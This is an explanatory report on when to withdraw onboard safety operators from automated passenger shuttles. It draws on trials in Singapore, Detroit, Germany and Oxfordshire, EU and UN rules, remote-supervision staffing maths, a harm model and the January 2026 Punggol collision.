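# When to withdraw the onboard safety operator from automated shuttles, and what passenger surveys can contribute

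## Automated shuttles, the operator on board and the decision to withdraw

An automated shuttle is a small passenger vehicle that drives itself on a public-transport service with a fixed route or a bounded area, typically between a station or bus interchange and nearby homes, shops and clinics. Most shuttles that carry the public still have an operator on board, a trained person who watches the driving and can take over or stop the vehicle. Withdrawal means ending the requirement to have an operator on board during passenger service. Transport authorities and companies are working out what evidence would justify withdrawal, and whether that evidence should include passengers' confidence.

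Automated shuttles are slow and small. In *Deployment Scenarios for First/Last-Mile Operations With Driverless Shuttles*, Zubin, van Oort and colleagues (2021) put their usual speed at 15 to 25 km/h and their usual capacity at 8 to 12 passengers. They counted 118 demonstrations in Europe since 2004, very few of which had become regular public transport; they give the Rivium ParkShuttle in Rotterdam as an example of one that did. Newer services are similar. For Punggol, a residential district of Singapore, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) planned round trips of 10 to 12 km with four to seven stops, in vehicles with five to eight seats, according to its *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025). The planned journey times imply average speeds of 13 to 18 km/h, including stops. WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) describes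 a free service that began with a route of about a mile and four stops.

Some shuttles carry people who stand or sit without a belt, and hard braking can throw them even at low speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, caps ordinary acceleration and braking for such passengers at 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of gravity. It also caps their rate of change at 5 m/s³, so braking takes roughly half a second to reach full strength. A shuttle that respects both limits needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 km/h, though the rules let it brake harder in an emergency.

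### Who is the fallback

SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 3, 4 and 5, the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on, which includes steering, braking, monitoring the road and responding to what is there. The relevant distinction for withdrawing the operator is between Levels 3 and 4, which differ in what happens when the system cannot continue driving.

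At Level 3, a human is the fallback. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, that person must respond in time to the system's requests for help, react to vehicle failures, and decide whether and how to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a snowstorm, in which a Level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop by itself, but only within a limited set of conditions. Level 5 has no such limits and does not exist in public transport.

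Shuttle makers aim for Level 4, and Zubin and colleagues define the shuttles as Level 4 vehicles. Yet almost all the pilot projects they reviewed had staff on board, whose job included traffic safety at crossings. So the design may be Level 4 while a person acts as the fallback in practice. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on *J3016*, gives a useful test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." By that test, the operator in a Level 4 shuttle is still driving. The level describes what the designers meant the system to do, and evidence is needed to show whether it does so reliably on a particular route.

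A Level 4 vehicle may drive itself only within its operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which an authority has approved automated driving. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, darkness, lane markings and the edge of its permitted area. A fixed route keeps the domain small, which is one reason shuttles look like good candidates for early withdrawal of the operator. But a heavy shower can still put a shuttle outside its domain on a familiar route.

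When that happens, or when something breaks, the vehicle must make a safe stop. The EU text calls the stopped state a "minimal risk condition", defined as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle should slow at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, halt in the safest place it can find, and stay there until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. The terminology is changing, and amendments to a draft United Nations regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), use the term "mitigated risk condition".

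A takeover is any moment when the onboard operator takes control or brakes, whether or not this was necessary. Preventing a collision counts as a takeover, and so does braking for a cyclist the shuttle had already detected.

The term "on-board operator" can mislead in European law, because this person cannot take over from the system, which does all the driving. The operator may ask the system to stop, approve a manoeuvre it proposes while the vehicle is stationary, have it move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h after a safe stop, or help passengers. The role is closer to an attendant's than to that of the operators in Punggol or Atlanta.

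A remote supervisor watches one or more vehicles from a control centre and can advise, authorise or stop them, but does not drive them. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a person giving remote assistance can tell a stuck vehicle where to go, while a remote driver takes over the whole driving task, which SAE does not count as real automated driving. The EU rules likewise forbid their "remote intervention operator" to drive. If the safety plan relies on a remote supervisor, the vehicle needs cameras covering the cabin and the surroundings, an audiovisual link for passengers, and powered doors that the control centre can open. Job titles also vary. A French transport ministry document, DGITM (2024), distinguishes the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures.

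### From the driving seat to an empty cabin

Withdrawal is easier to think about as a series of steps than as a switch:

1. **Operator in the driving seat.** This is how Punggol's service started. A visitor's account, SUTD's *Inside Punggol’s Autonomous Shuttle Trial*, describes an operator who sat behind the wheel without steering and kept constant watch, ready to take control.
2. **Operator elsewhere in the cabin.** Some shuttles have no driving seat to sit in. The ones that Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, put on campus roads in 2018 lacked a steering wheel and ordinary pedals, but a "safety conductor" was always on board and able to take control.
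3. **Attendant only.** A member of staff helps passengers and has no responsibility for the driving.
4. **Nobody on board.** A remote supervisor watches from a control centre, and passengers who need help have to call for it.

A service can skip a step, and a control centre may be involved from the start, as in Atlanta. The big change for the driving comes when an attendant replaces the operator, because nobody on board is then watching the road to catch the vehicle's mistakes. A passenger might not notice, since there is still somebody in a uniform by the door.

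For a passenger who uses a wheelchair or feels threatened by another rider, the bigger change may come when the attendant leaves, and crash rates do not measure its effects. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) raised this concern about the automated passenger cars now on trial in the city. They are not wheelchair accessible, and the companies propose to run them without a driver who could help older or disabled people get in. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency.

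News reports use "driverless" for nearly all of these arrangements. WSB-TV's headline applies it to the Atlanta shuttles, but the report says an attendant is always on board "to take over manual control if needed", which makes that attendant an operator. Time Out (2025) wrote of Punggol's "driverless vehicles" while noting that each would carry a safety operator. Mcity named its project the Driverless Shuttle. In GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), the word means more, because the automated-driving company Nuro had taken the safety driver out of its test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even with the driver's seat empty, someone else may be in the car. The word therefore tells readers little unless they also know who is on board and what that person can do to the vehicle's motion.

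### Who decides, and why they want the operator gone

Who decides varies from place to place. In London, according to the Transport Committee, the national government permits testing without asking Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The government also grants permits for passenger services, but only with the consent of Transport for London, which may weigh the application against local transport policy. The committee wants all of these powers moved to the city. In Singapore, one authority, the LTA, both assesses the vehicles and plans the services.

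EU regulation covers vehicle approval and leaves member states free to regulate how automated vehicles operate in local transport. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the scheme in place since 2022 allows up to 1,500 registrations a year of any one type of driverless vehicle. The Commission has begun to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, but this first step does not include shuttles on public roads.

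The service company, meaning the firm or agency that runs the shuttles, can keep an operator on board even where the law doesn't require one. Michigan changed its vehicle code in December 2016 so that the person operating an automated vehicle no longer had to sit inside it, as long as that person could take control in an emergency or the vehicle could stop safely. Mcity still kept a conductor on every shuttle, citing safety.

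Governments want to withdraw onboard operators largely because they are short of drivers. In August 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, presented automated vehicles as a way to ease the shortage, saying that bus drivers were getting harder to recruit and that two-thirds of taxi drivers were already 60 or over (AsiaOne, *NDR 2026*, 2026). In the same speech, he acknowledged that taxi and private-hire drivers fear for their livelihoods, and promised gradual expansion and retraining.

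A shuttle with an operator on board does little for that shortage, because it needs one trained person per vehicle, as a bus does, and carries perhaps eight passengers. If one remote supervisor could watch five shuttles (an illustrative number), staffing would fall from one person per shuttle to a fifth of a person. Adding an attendant to each vehicle would raise it to one and a fifth, more than before, though the attendants might need less training. Withdrawal therefore saves staff only if no employee remains on board, so anyone who wants it in order to save labour will find it hard to settle for replacing the operator with an attendant. It is less clear whether withdrawal would save money. Zubin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that lower costs, along with most of the other hoped-for benefits, could not yet be proven, because so few systems had got beyond the pilot stage.

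Mothership (2026) reported that the official condition for moving to fully remote operation in Punggol is that the vehicles first prove they can navigate the routes safely and reliably.

### Evidence with an operator, a decision about service without one

What would count as proof is less clear. Under the EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The draft UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). It is not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. Both standards apply to the automated driving itself, but most of the evidence comes from vehicles with an operator inside.

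*Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that automated passenger vehicles covered about 183,600 km between January and September, and that no road incident involving an automated vehicle had caused injury or death. The LTA gave updates on seven incidents between July and early December and found the automated vehicles not at fault in two. Four of the seven happened after September, so dividing incidents by distance would not give a meaningful rate. The record is encouraging, but the LTA's plan for Punggol keeps an operator on board at all times, even in full commercial service, so the kilometres driven there show how well the vehicle and the operator performed together.

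Two shuttles can have the same collision record with operators on board but differ in how safe they would be without them. Suppose the first shuttle would have ten collisions on its own over some long distance, and its alert operators prevent nine of them. The second would have one collision on its own over the same distance, and its operators prevent none. Both record one collision, but if the operators were withdrawn and nothing replaced them, the first would have ten times as many collisions as the second. Operator takeovers supply some of the information missing from the collision record, if someone can work out which takeovers were needed.

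Passenger surveys have the same weakness. By July 2026 more than 11,500 people had tried the Punggol shuttles, all with a trained person on board, and the LTA described their feedback as "overwhelmingly positive". The LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* reports that almost 60% of respondents preferred to choose where they got on and off. Removing the person on board is unlikely to change that preference, but it could affect how safe passengers feel. At Mcity the conductors' presence reassured newcomers, and the conductors also encouraged riders to fill in the survey about their attitudes to driverless shuttles. A high trust score in such a survey could reflect trust in the vehicle, trust in the conductor, or a mixture that the rider has never had reason to separate.

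Running the service without an operator would give direct evidence on both counts, but the evidence is supposed to justify taking that step. Companies partly address this problem by proceeding gradually. After removing the person from the driving seat, Nuro and its partner Uber planned to carry their own employees first and the public from early 2027. Employee trips provide evidence about real driving with no one at the wheel, but much less about passengers, since employees are poor stand-ins for members of the public such as a pensioner travelling to a clinic.

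## What the operator on board does and what has to replace it

Operators on Singapore's automated vehicles reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing", according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). They give feedback on how the vehicle performs, and they had to learn to drive with the steering wheel on the left, which is unusual in Singapore. ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) describes how one of the Punggol service companies prepares and checks its operators through daily briefings, supervisors who ride along, and reviews of cabin video.

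Much of the job has little to do with driving. Knightley and Avis (2024), in *Automated Passenger Services*, listed 66 tasks that British bus, coach and private-hire drivers do for passengers besides steering, braking and watching the road. They drew the list from published research, two round tables and ten interviews, then judged whether a vehicle without staff could do each task. They thought technology could take over 24 with relative ease and another 21 with more work. They rated 15 as difficult and found no adequate substitute for the other six. Of the 21 tasks in these last two groups, 17 concern safety or physical access. The ratings are the team's own judgement of technical feasibility and don't account for cost or public acceptance.

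Some of the 66, such as loading a coach's luggage hold, rarely come up on a small shuttle. The table groups the rest, along with the driving, into nine tasks.

| Task | Proposed replacement | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vehicle sensors and software | The vehicle detects hazards and responds to them itself | It misreads something and does not ask for help, because it has registered no problem |
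| Taking over | Safe stop, then a remote supervisor | The vehicle stops and calls the control centre | It stops abruptly or in a bad place |
| Restarting after a stop | Vehicle checks and remote authorisation | A supervisor looks at the camera images and approves the next move | The reply comes late, the link drops, or the cameras miss something |
| Checking belts and loading | Belt sensors, cabin cameras, announcements | The vehicle stays put until everyone has a belt on and nobody is in excess | Passengers ignore the message or block the camera |
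| Helping disabled passengers | Automatic ramp and wheelchair restraint; an attendant or station staff | The ramp extends at the stop and the restraint locks the chair | The ramp does not fit the kerb, or the stop has no staff |
| Falls and illness | Cabin cameras, intercom, remote supervisor | Software or another passenger raises the alarm and the supervisor calls an ambulance | The system misses a quiet emergency or mistakes sleep for one, and nobody can give first aid |
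| Fire and evacuation | Smoke detectors, remotely opened doors, recorded instructions | The vehicle stops, opens its doors and tells people to leave | A passenger cannot get out alone or cannot hear the instructions |
| Conflict between passengers | Cameras, emergency button, intercom | The supervisor speaks to the cabin and calls the police | The aggressor takes no notice, and help is minutes away |
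| Explaining and reassuring | Screens, announcements, intercom; an attendant at first | A display shows what the vehicle detects and plans to do | A blind passenger cannot use the screen, and a worried one may want a person |

### Watching, taking over and starting again

MultiCAV, a British project, ran an automated electric minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023, first around a business park and then on public roads to a railway station, at up to 65 km/h. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed all six operators and their trainer. The operators had driven buses for 4 to 16 years. They usually worked in pairs, and the trainer told them to take control whenever they were in doubt. On the business park, three of the operators reported taking over two to four times per run, not counting takeovers for roadworks or at places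 that always needed manual driving. A run lasted about 12 minutes, so they took over 10 to 20 times an hour.

By the second route, the operators trusted the minibus more and took over less often for safety. But they had learned where it tended to brake harshly, and when they had passengers they took control before it got there. One operator did this regularly by the entrance to an old power station. A remote supervisor can't make that kind of takeover, because they are called only after the vehicle has stopped, so the vehicle itself has to drive more smoothly.

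Neither route had a safety incident or a near miss. However, the study relied on what the operators said, and they enjoyed the work and wanted more of it. The study did not measure how quickly they reacted.

*Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024) reports how often operators intervened manually on three services in and around Hamburg. Over 32 rides, researchers recorded 6.4 interventions an hour in the HafenCity district, 22.7 in the old town of Lauenburg and 30 in suburban Bergedorf. The typical reasons were mundane, such as a badly parked vehicle, an oncoming car that needed room in a narrow street or, in Bergedorf, a junction where the shuttle needed a person's clearance to go on. Only 7% to 15% of the logged events were time-critical. The others could in principle wait for a remote supervisor, but the vehicle would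 have to handle the urgent ones itself.

Restarting was a particular problem in Detroit, during a 13-week pilot for older and disabled people early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The pilot carried about 1,500 passengers between two residential communities and a medical centre. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* that the shuttle stopped at junctions but could not predict what crossing traffic would do, so the operator decided when it should go. After any manual driving, the operator also had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its route and ten degrees of the right heading before switching the automation back on. If the shuttle then planned a wrong path, it could brake hard or turn sharply. It once swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.

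Decisions at junctions are hard to hand over to a control centre. A gap in traffic may last only a few seconds, and a supervisor sees it late over a video link, so it may have closed by the time the approval arrives. The vehicle must therefore be able to assess gaps itself, and once it can, there is little need for remote approval.

The main gap in remote supervision as a substitute for the operator is that a supervisor who waits for a call from the vehicle can't respond to problems the vehicle fails to detect. The Detroit shuttle braked for a fallen traffic cone, apparently lost sight of it in a blind spot, moved off again and crushed it. The operator on board didn't prevent this, but had a chance to intervene that a supervisor waiting for a call would not have had.

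The operators in these studies often worked in poor conditions. At the three German sites, 40 of 41 comments about workplace ergonomics were negative. Some operators stood for whole shifts because they couldn't see the traffic from a passenger seat, and one kept hitting the emergency button with an elbow or shoulder. In Detroit, operators sat on a backless spare seat with the status screen above their heads. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, saw similar problems in several US cities, including one site where heavy traffic and frequent interventions left staff mentally and physically tired. Better seats and screens would fix some of these problems cheaply. If an authority compares remote supervision with an onboard operator working in such conditions, remote supervision will look better than it should.

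### Passengers who need help

Knightley and Avis found no adequate substitute for six of the operator's jobs. For one of them, helping people with crutches or other mobility aids get in and out, they found no candidate at all. Other access jobs have partial solutions. The Detroit shuttle had a ramp, but some stops had no room for one long enough to give a gentle slope. Its hooks held a wheelchair securely, but passengers struggled to fasten them alone, especially the hooks behind the chair. The most promising automatic system, a docking station with a seat belt that fastens itself, was in early development in 2024. It would also have to confirm to passengers, in a form they can perceive, that the chair is secure.

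Older and disabled riders in a Detroit pilot regarded the operator as essential. Pandemic rules allowed only one passenger at a time, so the pilot provides no evidence of what would happen if a shuttle without staff became crowded or its passengers quarreled.

Grab requires every passenger on its Punggol shuttles to wear a seat belt before the journey begins. A sensor can check this, but it can't buckle the belt for someone with weak hands. Judging whether a standing passenger is steady enough for the vehicle to pull away is much harder. Cameras with image recognition exist, but people's gaits differ, and someone may block the lens. Standing passengers can be hurt even at low speed. In Detroit, a passenger standing and holding a support ring lost balance in an emergency stop and suffered minor injuries. If everyone has a seat and a belt, most of this task disappears, although people still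 have to reach their seats before the vehicle moves.

When a passenger may be ill, whatever replaces the operator can raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. An operator would have found out by speaking to him. Missing a real emergency is worse, and it could happen because a passenger who has had a stroke may also look asleep.

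An emergency button helps only if the right person answers it. In the US service that Fox and Martelaro studied, the onboard button connected passengers to a support centre overseas instead of the local team monitoring the shuttles. The vehicle would have met a requirement to have an emergency call button, but it might have failed a test in which someone pressed the button and asked for an ambulance.

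When a fight breaks out on board, someone has to notice it, stop the vehicle and then deal with it. Noticing it is one of the six hardest jobs on the British list. Cameras might recognise aggressive movement, and the doors could stay shut when someone at the stop seems drunk and threatening. But slurred speech and an unsteady walk can also come from a disability, and a person in uniform can ask about the cause. Uniforms also deter trouble, though Knightley and Avis thought other means could do the same with more work.

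Of the operator's tasks, screens are best at explaining the vehicle. Grab's screen shows passengers what the sensors detect and which manoeuvre comes next. The Oxfordshire minibus gained a sign that lit up when it was driving itself. The operators liked the sign because some passengers on the earlier route hadn't realised the vehicle was driving itself. But Knightley and Avis put being a friendly face among the difficult jobs. Researchers can use surveys to find out how much a human presence reassures riders.

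### How a remote supervisor helps a stuck shuttle

Suppose a delivery van has stopped across a shuttle's path.

1. The shuttle detects the van and finds no way past that it may take on its own.
2. It makes a safe stop.
3. It sends a request to the control centre, with camera images and sensor data.
4. A supervisor accepts the request and works out what is going on.
5. The supervisor approves a path around the van, or tells the shuttle to wait.
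6. The shuttle checks the road again and drives the manoeuvre itself, stopping if anything gets in the way.

If that fails, someone has to go out to the vehicle.

This is remote assistance, and in 2023 it was the only kind of remote operation that German law allowed on public roads, according to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023). Its researchers designed a control-centre desk for Level 4 shuttle buses and tested it in a laboratory on routine requests, timing each task from the moment the supervisor accepted the request. That is sensible for judging a desk, but it leaves out the time passengers wait between the shuttle stopping and the supervisor accepting the request.

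In remote driving, where a person steers and brakes over the data link, delay is a direct hazard. Zhong and colleagues warn that a lag of half a second may cause a crash. A shuttle at 25 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in that time. With remote assistance, the same lag only keeps a stationary vehicle waiting a little longer, provided the vehicle checks the road again at step 6. If it skips that check and acts on an approval based on an old picture, the delay is hazardous again.

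A lost connection should also be safe, in the narrow sense that the shuttle stays where it is. But the passengers stay there too, perhaps in the middle of a junction, and the intercom may have failed as well. Losing the network can also cause the stop. The Detroit shuttle located itself using satellite corrections sent over a mobile network, and it could brake hard when it lost the signal. If a vehicle relies on one network for both positioning and calls, a single outage could strand the passengers and cut them off from help.

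Even with a good link, the supervisor has to notice the call. Fox and Martelaro observed remote staff working with more than ten windows open. Critical alerts appeared only as a silent visual cue in one tab of one program. Some diagnostic data never reached the control room, so people sent photographs of the problem through a messaging app.

### How many shuttles one person can supervise

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, treat staffing a remote centre as a trade-off between the number of staff, the reliability of their support and the safety of the vehicles. Queueing theory can quantify this trade-off. The load on the centre is A = λ/μ, where λ is the number of calls per hour and μ is the number one supervisor can clear per hour.

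If five shuttles each call 6.4 times an hour, the lowest of the German rates, and each call takes one minute, then λ = 32, μ = 60 and A = 0.53. One supervisor would be busy about half the time, but calls come at random and sometimes overlap.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a strict model in which a call that finds every supervisor busy counts as a failure. With k supervisors, the share of calls that fail is

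P = (Aᵏ/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

and the centre needs the smallest k that brings P below whatever risk it will tolerate. For the five shuttles, P is 35% with one supervisor, 8.5% with two, 1.5% with three and 0.2% with four. If the authority tolerates 1%, five shuttles need four supervisors, and the service has saved almost nobody.

That is too strict for a shuttle that has already stopped safely, because its call can wait. If calls queue instead, one supervisor can handle them. About 37% of calls then wait, for 80 seconds on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the shuttle has stopped and why. An 80-second wait is a nuisance if the shuttle is stuck behind a parked van but a serious delay if a passenger has stopped breathing, so emergency calls need to skip the queue or go to someone else.

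The result depends heavily on the inputs. At the Bergedorf rate of 30 an hour, five running shuttles would generate calls two and a half times as fast as one person could clear them. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate based on a much lower rate, the one disengagement every 397 hours that Waymo's robotaxis recorded in Californian testing in 2018. At that rate, a hundred vehicles together would call about once every four hours. The estimate is that 19,072 remote staff working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each call took five minutes.

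The German rate is about 2,500 times higher, but the comparison is rough because the German figures include everything a person on board did by hand, in shuttles from 2020 and 2021. Newer vehicles would probably need much less intervention. In 2024, no jurisdiction required one remote operator per vehicle. No general ratio would make sense when call rates differ this much, so a service company needs the rate for its own vehicles on its own route.

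It also needs the call rate on a bad day, because these formulas assume that calls are independent, but a cloudburst or a network fault can stop every shuttle at once. On a smaller scale, SUTD's visitors in Punggol saw two shuttles block each other on a narrow path near a shopping centre until the operator helped to clear the jam. Without an operator on board, the jam could have produced two calls in the same minute, each about the other vehicle.

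*Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remotely guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that people can handle parallel requests within limits. Participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. However, they were alert and rested, which operators at the end of a night shift may not be.

### The case for keeping someone on board

In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (2022), Martelaro, Fox and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued that buses and vans would very probably still need skilled operators. They noted that US buses are already very safe, with about 40 occupant deaths a year against some 23,000 in cars and other light vehicles. Automation therefore offers a smaller safety gain on buses, and it can introduce new kinds of crash. Experienced operators anticipate hazards that are not yet visible, such as a person stepping out at a likely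 spot. They also look after the cabin. In 2022 there was no industry standard for wheelchair ramps and restraints that work without a driver, although US law requires transit services to accommodate disabled passengers.

The researchers also asked for a formal hazard analysis of buses at Levels 3 to 5, which nobody had done. The Federal Transit Administration had commissioned one for Levels 0 to 2, and it found that a skilled operator offset many of the risks. The researchers wanted the new analysis to compare operation with and without a skilled operator, and to include frontline workers and their unions, who know what goes wrong on the road.

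Unions do not all ask for the same thing. *Autonomous vehicles in Singapore* (2026), from the national trade union federation NTUC, reports that labour MPs called for closer monitoring of taxi and private-hire drivers' earnings and more help for those who have to change jobs. A government could meet these demands and still withdraw every operator from its shuttles, and keeping the operators would not by itself meet them.

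The technical part of the Carnegie Mellon case has weakened since 2022. Even then, it accepted that slow shuttles in controlled surroundings might run fully automated, and noted that France had approved a 12-person shuttle to run without a driver on board. Waymo's driverless cars have now reached 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), although they keep encountering situations they are not prepared to handle. The argument about the cabin has held up better, because improvements in automated driving do not help fasten a wheelchair.

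Martelaro and colleagues point out that people who supervise instead of driving get worse at driving, while the automation leaves them only the hardest situations to handle. They conclude that operators need more training. But the same evidence also suggests that an operator who hardly ever intervenes becomes a weaker safeguard every year, so it would be odd to keep one on board only as a safeguard.

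Supporters of withdrawal reply that the alternative may be no service. Zhong and colleagues cite a possible shortage of up to 200,000 bus drivers in the United States, which would hit older and disabled people hardest because they depend most on public transport. Flower and colleagues add that automation could allow more services on the same budget, though they thought operators essential for the immediate future. The argument is strong for passengers who can board, sit down and get off alone, but those who can't would be unable to use an unstaffed shuttle however often it ran. In the Detroit pilot, the people who most needed the service were also the most reliant on the operator.

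Another reply is that other forms of transport manage without some of these tasks. Knightley and Avis observe that nobody checks that every train passenger is steady before departure. A service company could reasonably drop a task for that reason, but it would have to show that the comparison holds for a shuttle in traffic, which has to brake for cyclists when a train doesn't.

### A tested replacement for each task

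Good performance on one of the operator's tasks does not make up for failure on another. A shuttle could drive a million kilometres without a collision and still leave a wheelchair user at the kerb, and an average across tasks would hide that failure. Before the operator is withdrawn, each task therefore needs either a replacement that has passed a test on the actual service or a stated reason why the service can do without it.

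Much of the testing can happen while the operator is still on board. The operator stays seated, steps in only to prevent harm, and logs every time a passenger needed help or someone had to press the restart button. Rare events can be tested through drills in which staff cut the data link, press the emergency button on a Sunday night, or evacuate a shuttle carrying a wheelchair user and nobody who can help.

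The operator's tasks can be handed over in stages. An attendant can replace the operator once the vehicle and the control centre can do the driving tasks, and the attendant can leave once the passenger tasks can also be done without anyone on board. Punggol's condition for fully remote operation is that the shuttles navigate the routes safely and reliably. This covers only the first three rows of the table, so the other six need separate tests.

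## How the operator's presence changes the safety record

Operators hide some of a shuttle's faults by correcting them in time, but they can also cause collisions. Withdrawing the operator removes both effects, so whether the service becomes safer depends on which effect was larger.

### Harm with an operator and without one

Let V be the rate of dangerous vehicle errors, meaning occasions when the vehicle does something, or fails to do something, that will end in harm unless a person steps in. Let c be the share of those errors that the operator catches, and H the rate of harm that the operator causes, for example by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment. Then:

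Harm rate with an operator = V(1 − c) + H

Without an operator, all of V gets through. The operator's own mistakes disappear, but remote supervisors can make new ones, and a shuttle stranded in traffic can cause a crash or delay help for a sick passenger. If R is the rate of this added harm:

Harm rate without an operator = V + R

Withdrawing the operator lowers harm only if Vc + R is less than H. Even if R is zero, Vc must be less than H, which means the operator must cause more harm than they prevent.

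Here are two invented cases, in harmful events per million kilometres, with R at zero:

| | V | c | H | With an operator | Without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle A | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Shuttle B | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |

With operators on board, the two shuttles have similar safety records. Withdrawing the operator would more than triple the harm from shuttle A but roughly halve the harm from shuttle B. Withdrawal would leave the level of harm unchanged at V = H/c, or about 2.2 errors per million kilometres. It would no longer reduce harm from shuttle B if remote supervision and stranded vehicles added 1.1 harmful events per million kilometres.

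The invented H of 2 may overstate the case for withdrawal. If operators caused harm only once in ten million kilometres, V would have to fall below about 0.11 before withdrawing them reduced harm. An authority might allow withdrawal well before that, because the benchmark in the EU rules is a manually driven vehicle, not the same automated vehicle with an operator on board. A shuttle could therefore pass the EU test and still become more dangerous when the operator is withdrawn.

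The supervised record alone can't settle the matter because it gives one number for three unknowns. Shuttle A's rate of 3 would also fit a vehicle with V = 1 whose operators catch nothing and cause two harmful events, or one with V = 30 whose operators catch 90% of its errors and cause no harm.

### The Punggol collision of January 2026

On 17 January 2026, an automated vehicle that the service company ComfortDelGro was testing in Punggol hit a road divider on Edgedale Plains. According to the LTA (2026), the vehicle detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the adjacent lane as a precaution. The operator saw no obvious reason for the lane change and took manual control, which switched off the automated driving partway through the manoeuvre. The operator couldn't complete the manoeuvre in time to avoid the divider. The LTA described the collision as minor.

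The LTA and ComfortDelGro used a simulation to review the incident and found that the vehicle would probably have completed the lane change safely and returned to its course if the operator had not intervened. They also reviewed the procedures for switching between automated and manual driving and for deciding when the operator should intervene. ComfortDelGro was due to resume its runs on 30 January.

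If the simulation is right, the collision counts towards H. The vehicle also contributed, though, by reacting to something that did not exist. The LTA judged that it manoeuvred "correctly", but that judgement applies to its response to the nonexistent object. To the operator, this kind of avoidance may look just like a steering fault. An operator following the MultiCAV trainer's rule, to take over whenever in doubt, would have done the same.

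Telling operators to intervene early raises both c and H, because they catch more errors but also interrupt more manoeuvres that would have been fine. Telling them to hold back lowers both. Early intervention is sensible while the vehicle makes many dangerous errors, but as V falls, it prevents less harm and may cause as much as before. A screen showing the operator what the vehicle has detected and what it plans to do next could help improve c without raising H.

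Singapore requires service companies to plan for this. Under the rules described in the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026), they must set out the conditions that call for a takeover or emergency braking, the operator's role, and the response to incidents. The LTA and a testing centre at Nanyang Technological University evaluate the plans before the vehicles go on public roads. In the ministry's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, said the collision showed the value of a period in which operators get used to how the vehicles behave. H therefore depends partly on operators' experience, and a record from a service's first months may overstate it.

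### Replaying a takeover without the operator

Counterfactual simulation means replaying a takeover in software to estimate what the vehicle would have done without it. In outline:

1. Engineers take the vehicle's log from the seconds before the takeover.
2. They rebuild the scene, with the road layout and the position and speed of everything the sensors recorded.
3. They remove the operator's input and let the driving software carry on, in the version the vehicle was running that day.
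4. They choose how the other road users move from then on.
5. They check whether the simulated vehicle hits anything or comes too close.
6. They repeat the run with small changes in timing, speed and road grip, since the real event could have gone several ways.

Step 4 is the difficult one. Suppose an operator brakes for a cyclist, who then rides across in front of the shuttle. If the engineers replay the cyclist's recorded path while the simulated shuttle keeps going, the two may collide, although a real cyclist might have seen the shuttle and stopped. If they program the cyclist to give way every time, the shuttle will look safer than it is. The simulations should include cyclists who notice the shuttle and cyclists who don't, in proportions that match real behaviour on that route.

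The log can also be incomplete. If the sensors missed a child behind a parked van, the rebuilt scene may not contain the child, in which case the simulated shuttle will drive through safely. The operator mattered most in takeovers like this. Engineers can guard against the error by checking the log against separate camera footage and the operator's own account. If the detection software was at fault, engineers also have to rerun it on the raw sensor data to find out whether the fault would have persisted. Once the simulated shuttle leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to generate some of that data, because the real sensors never recorded the road from those positions.

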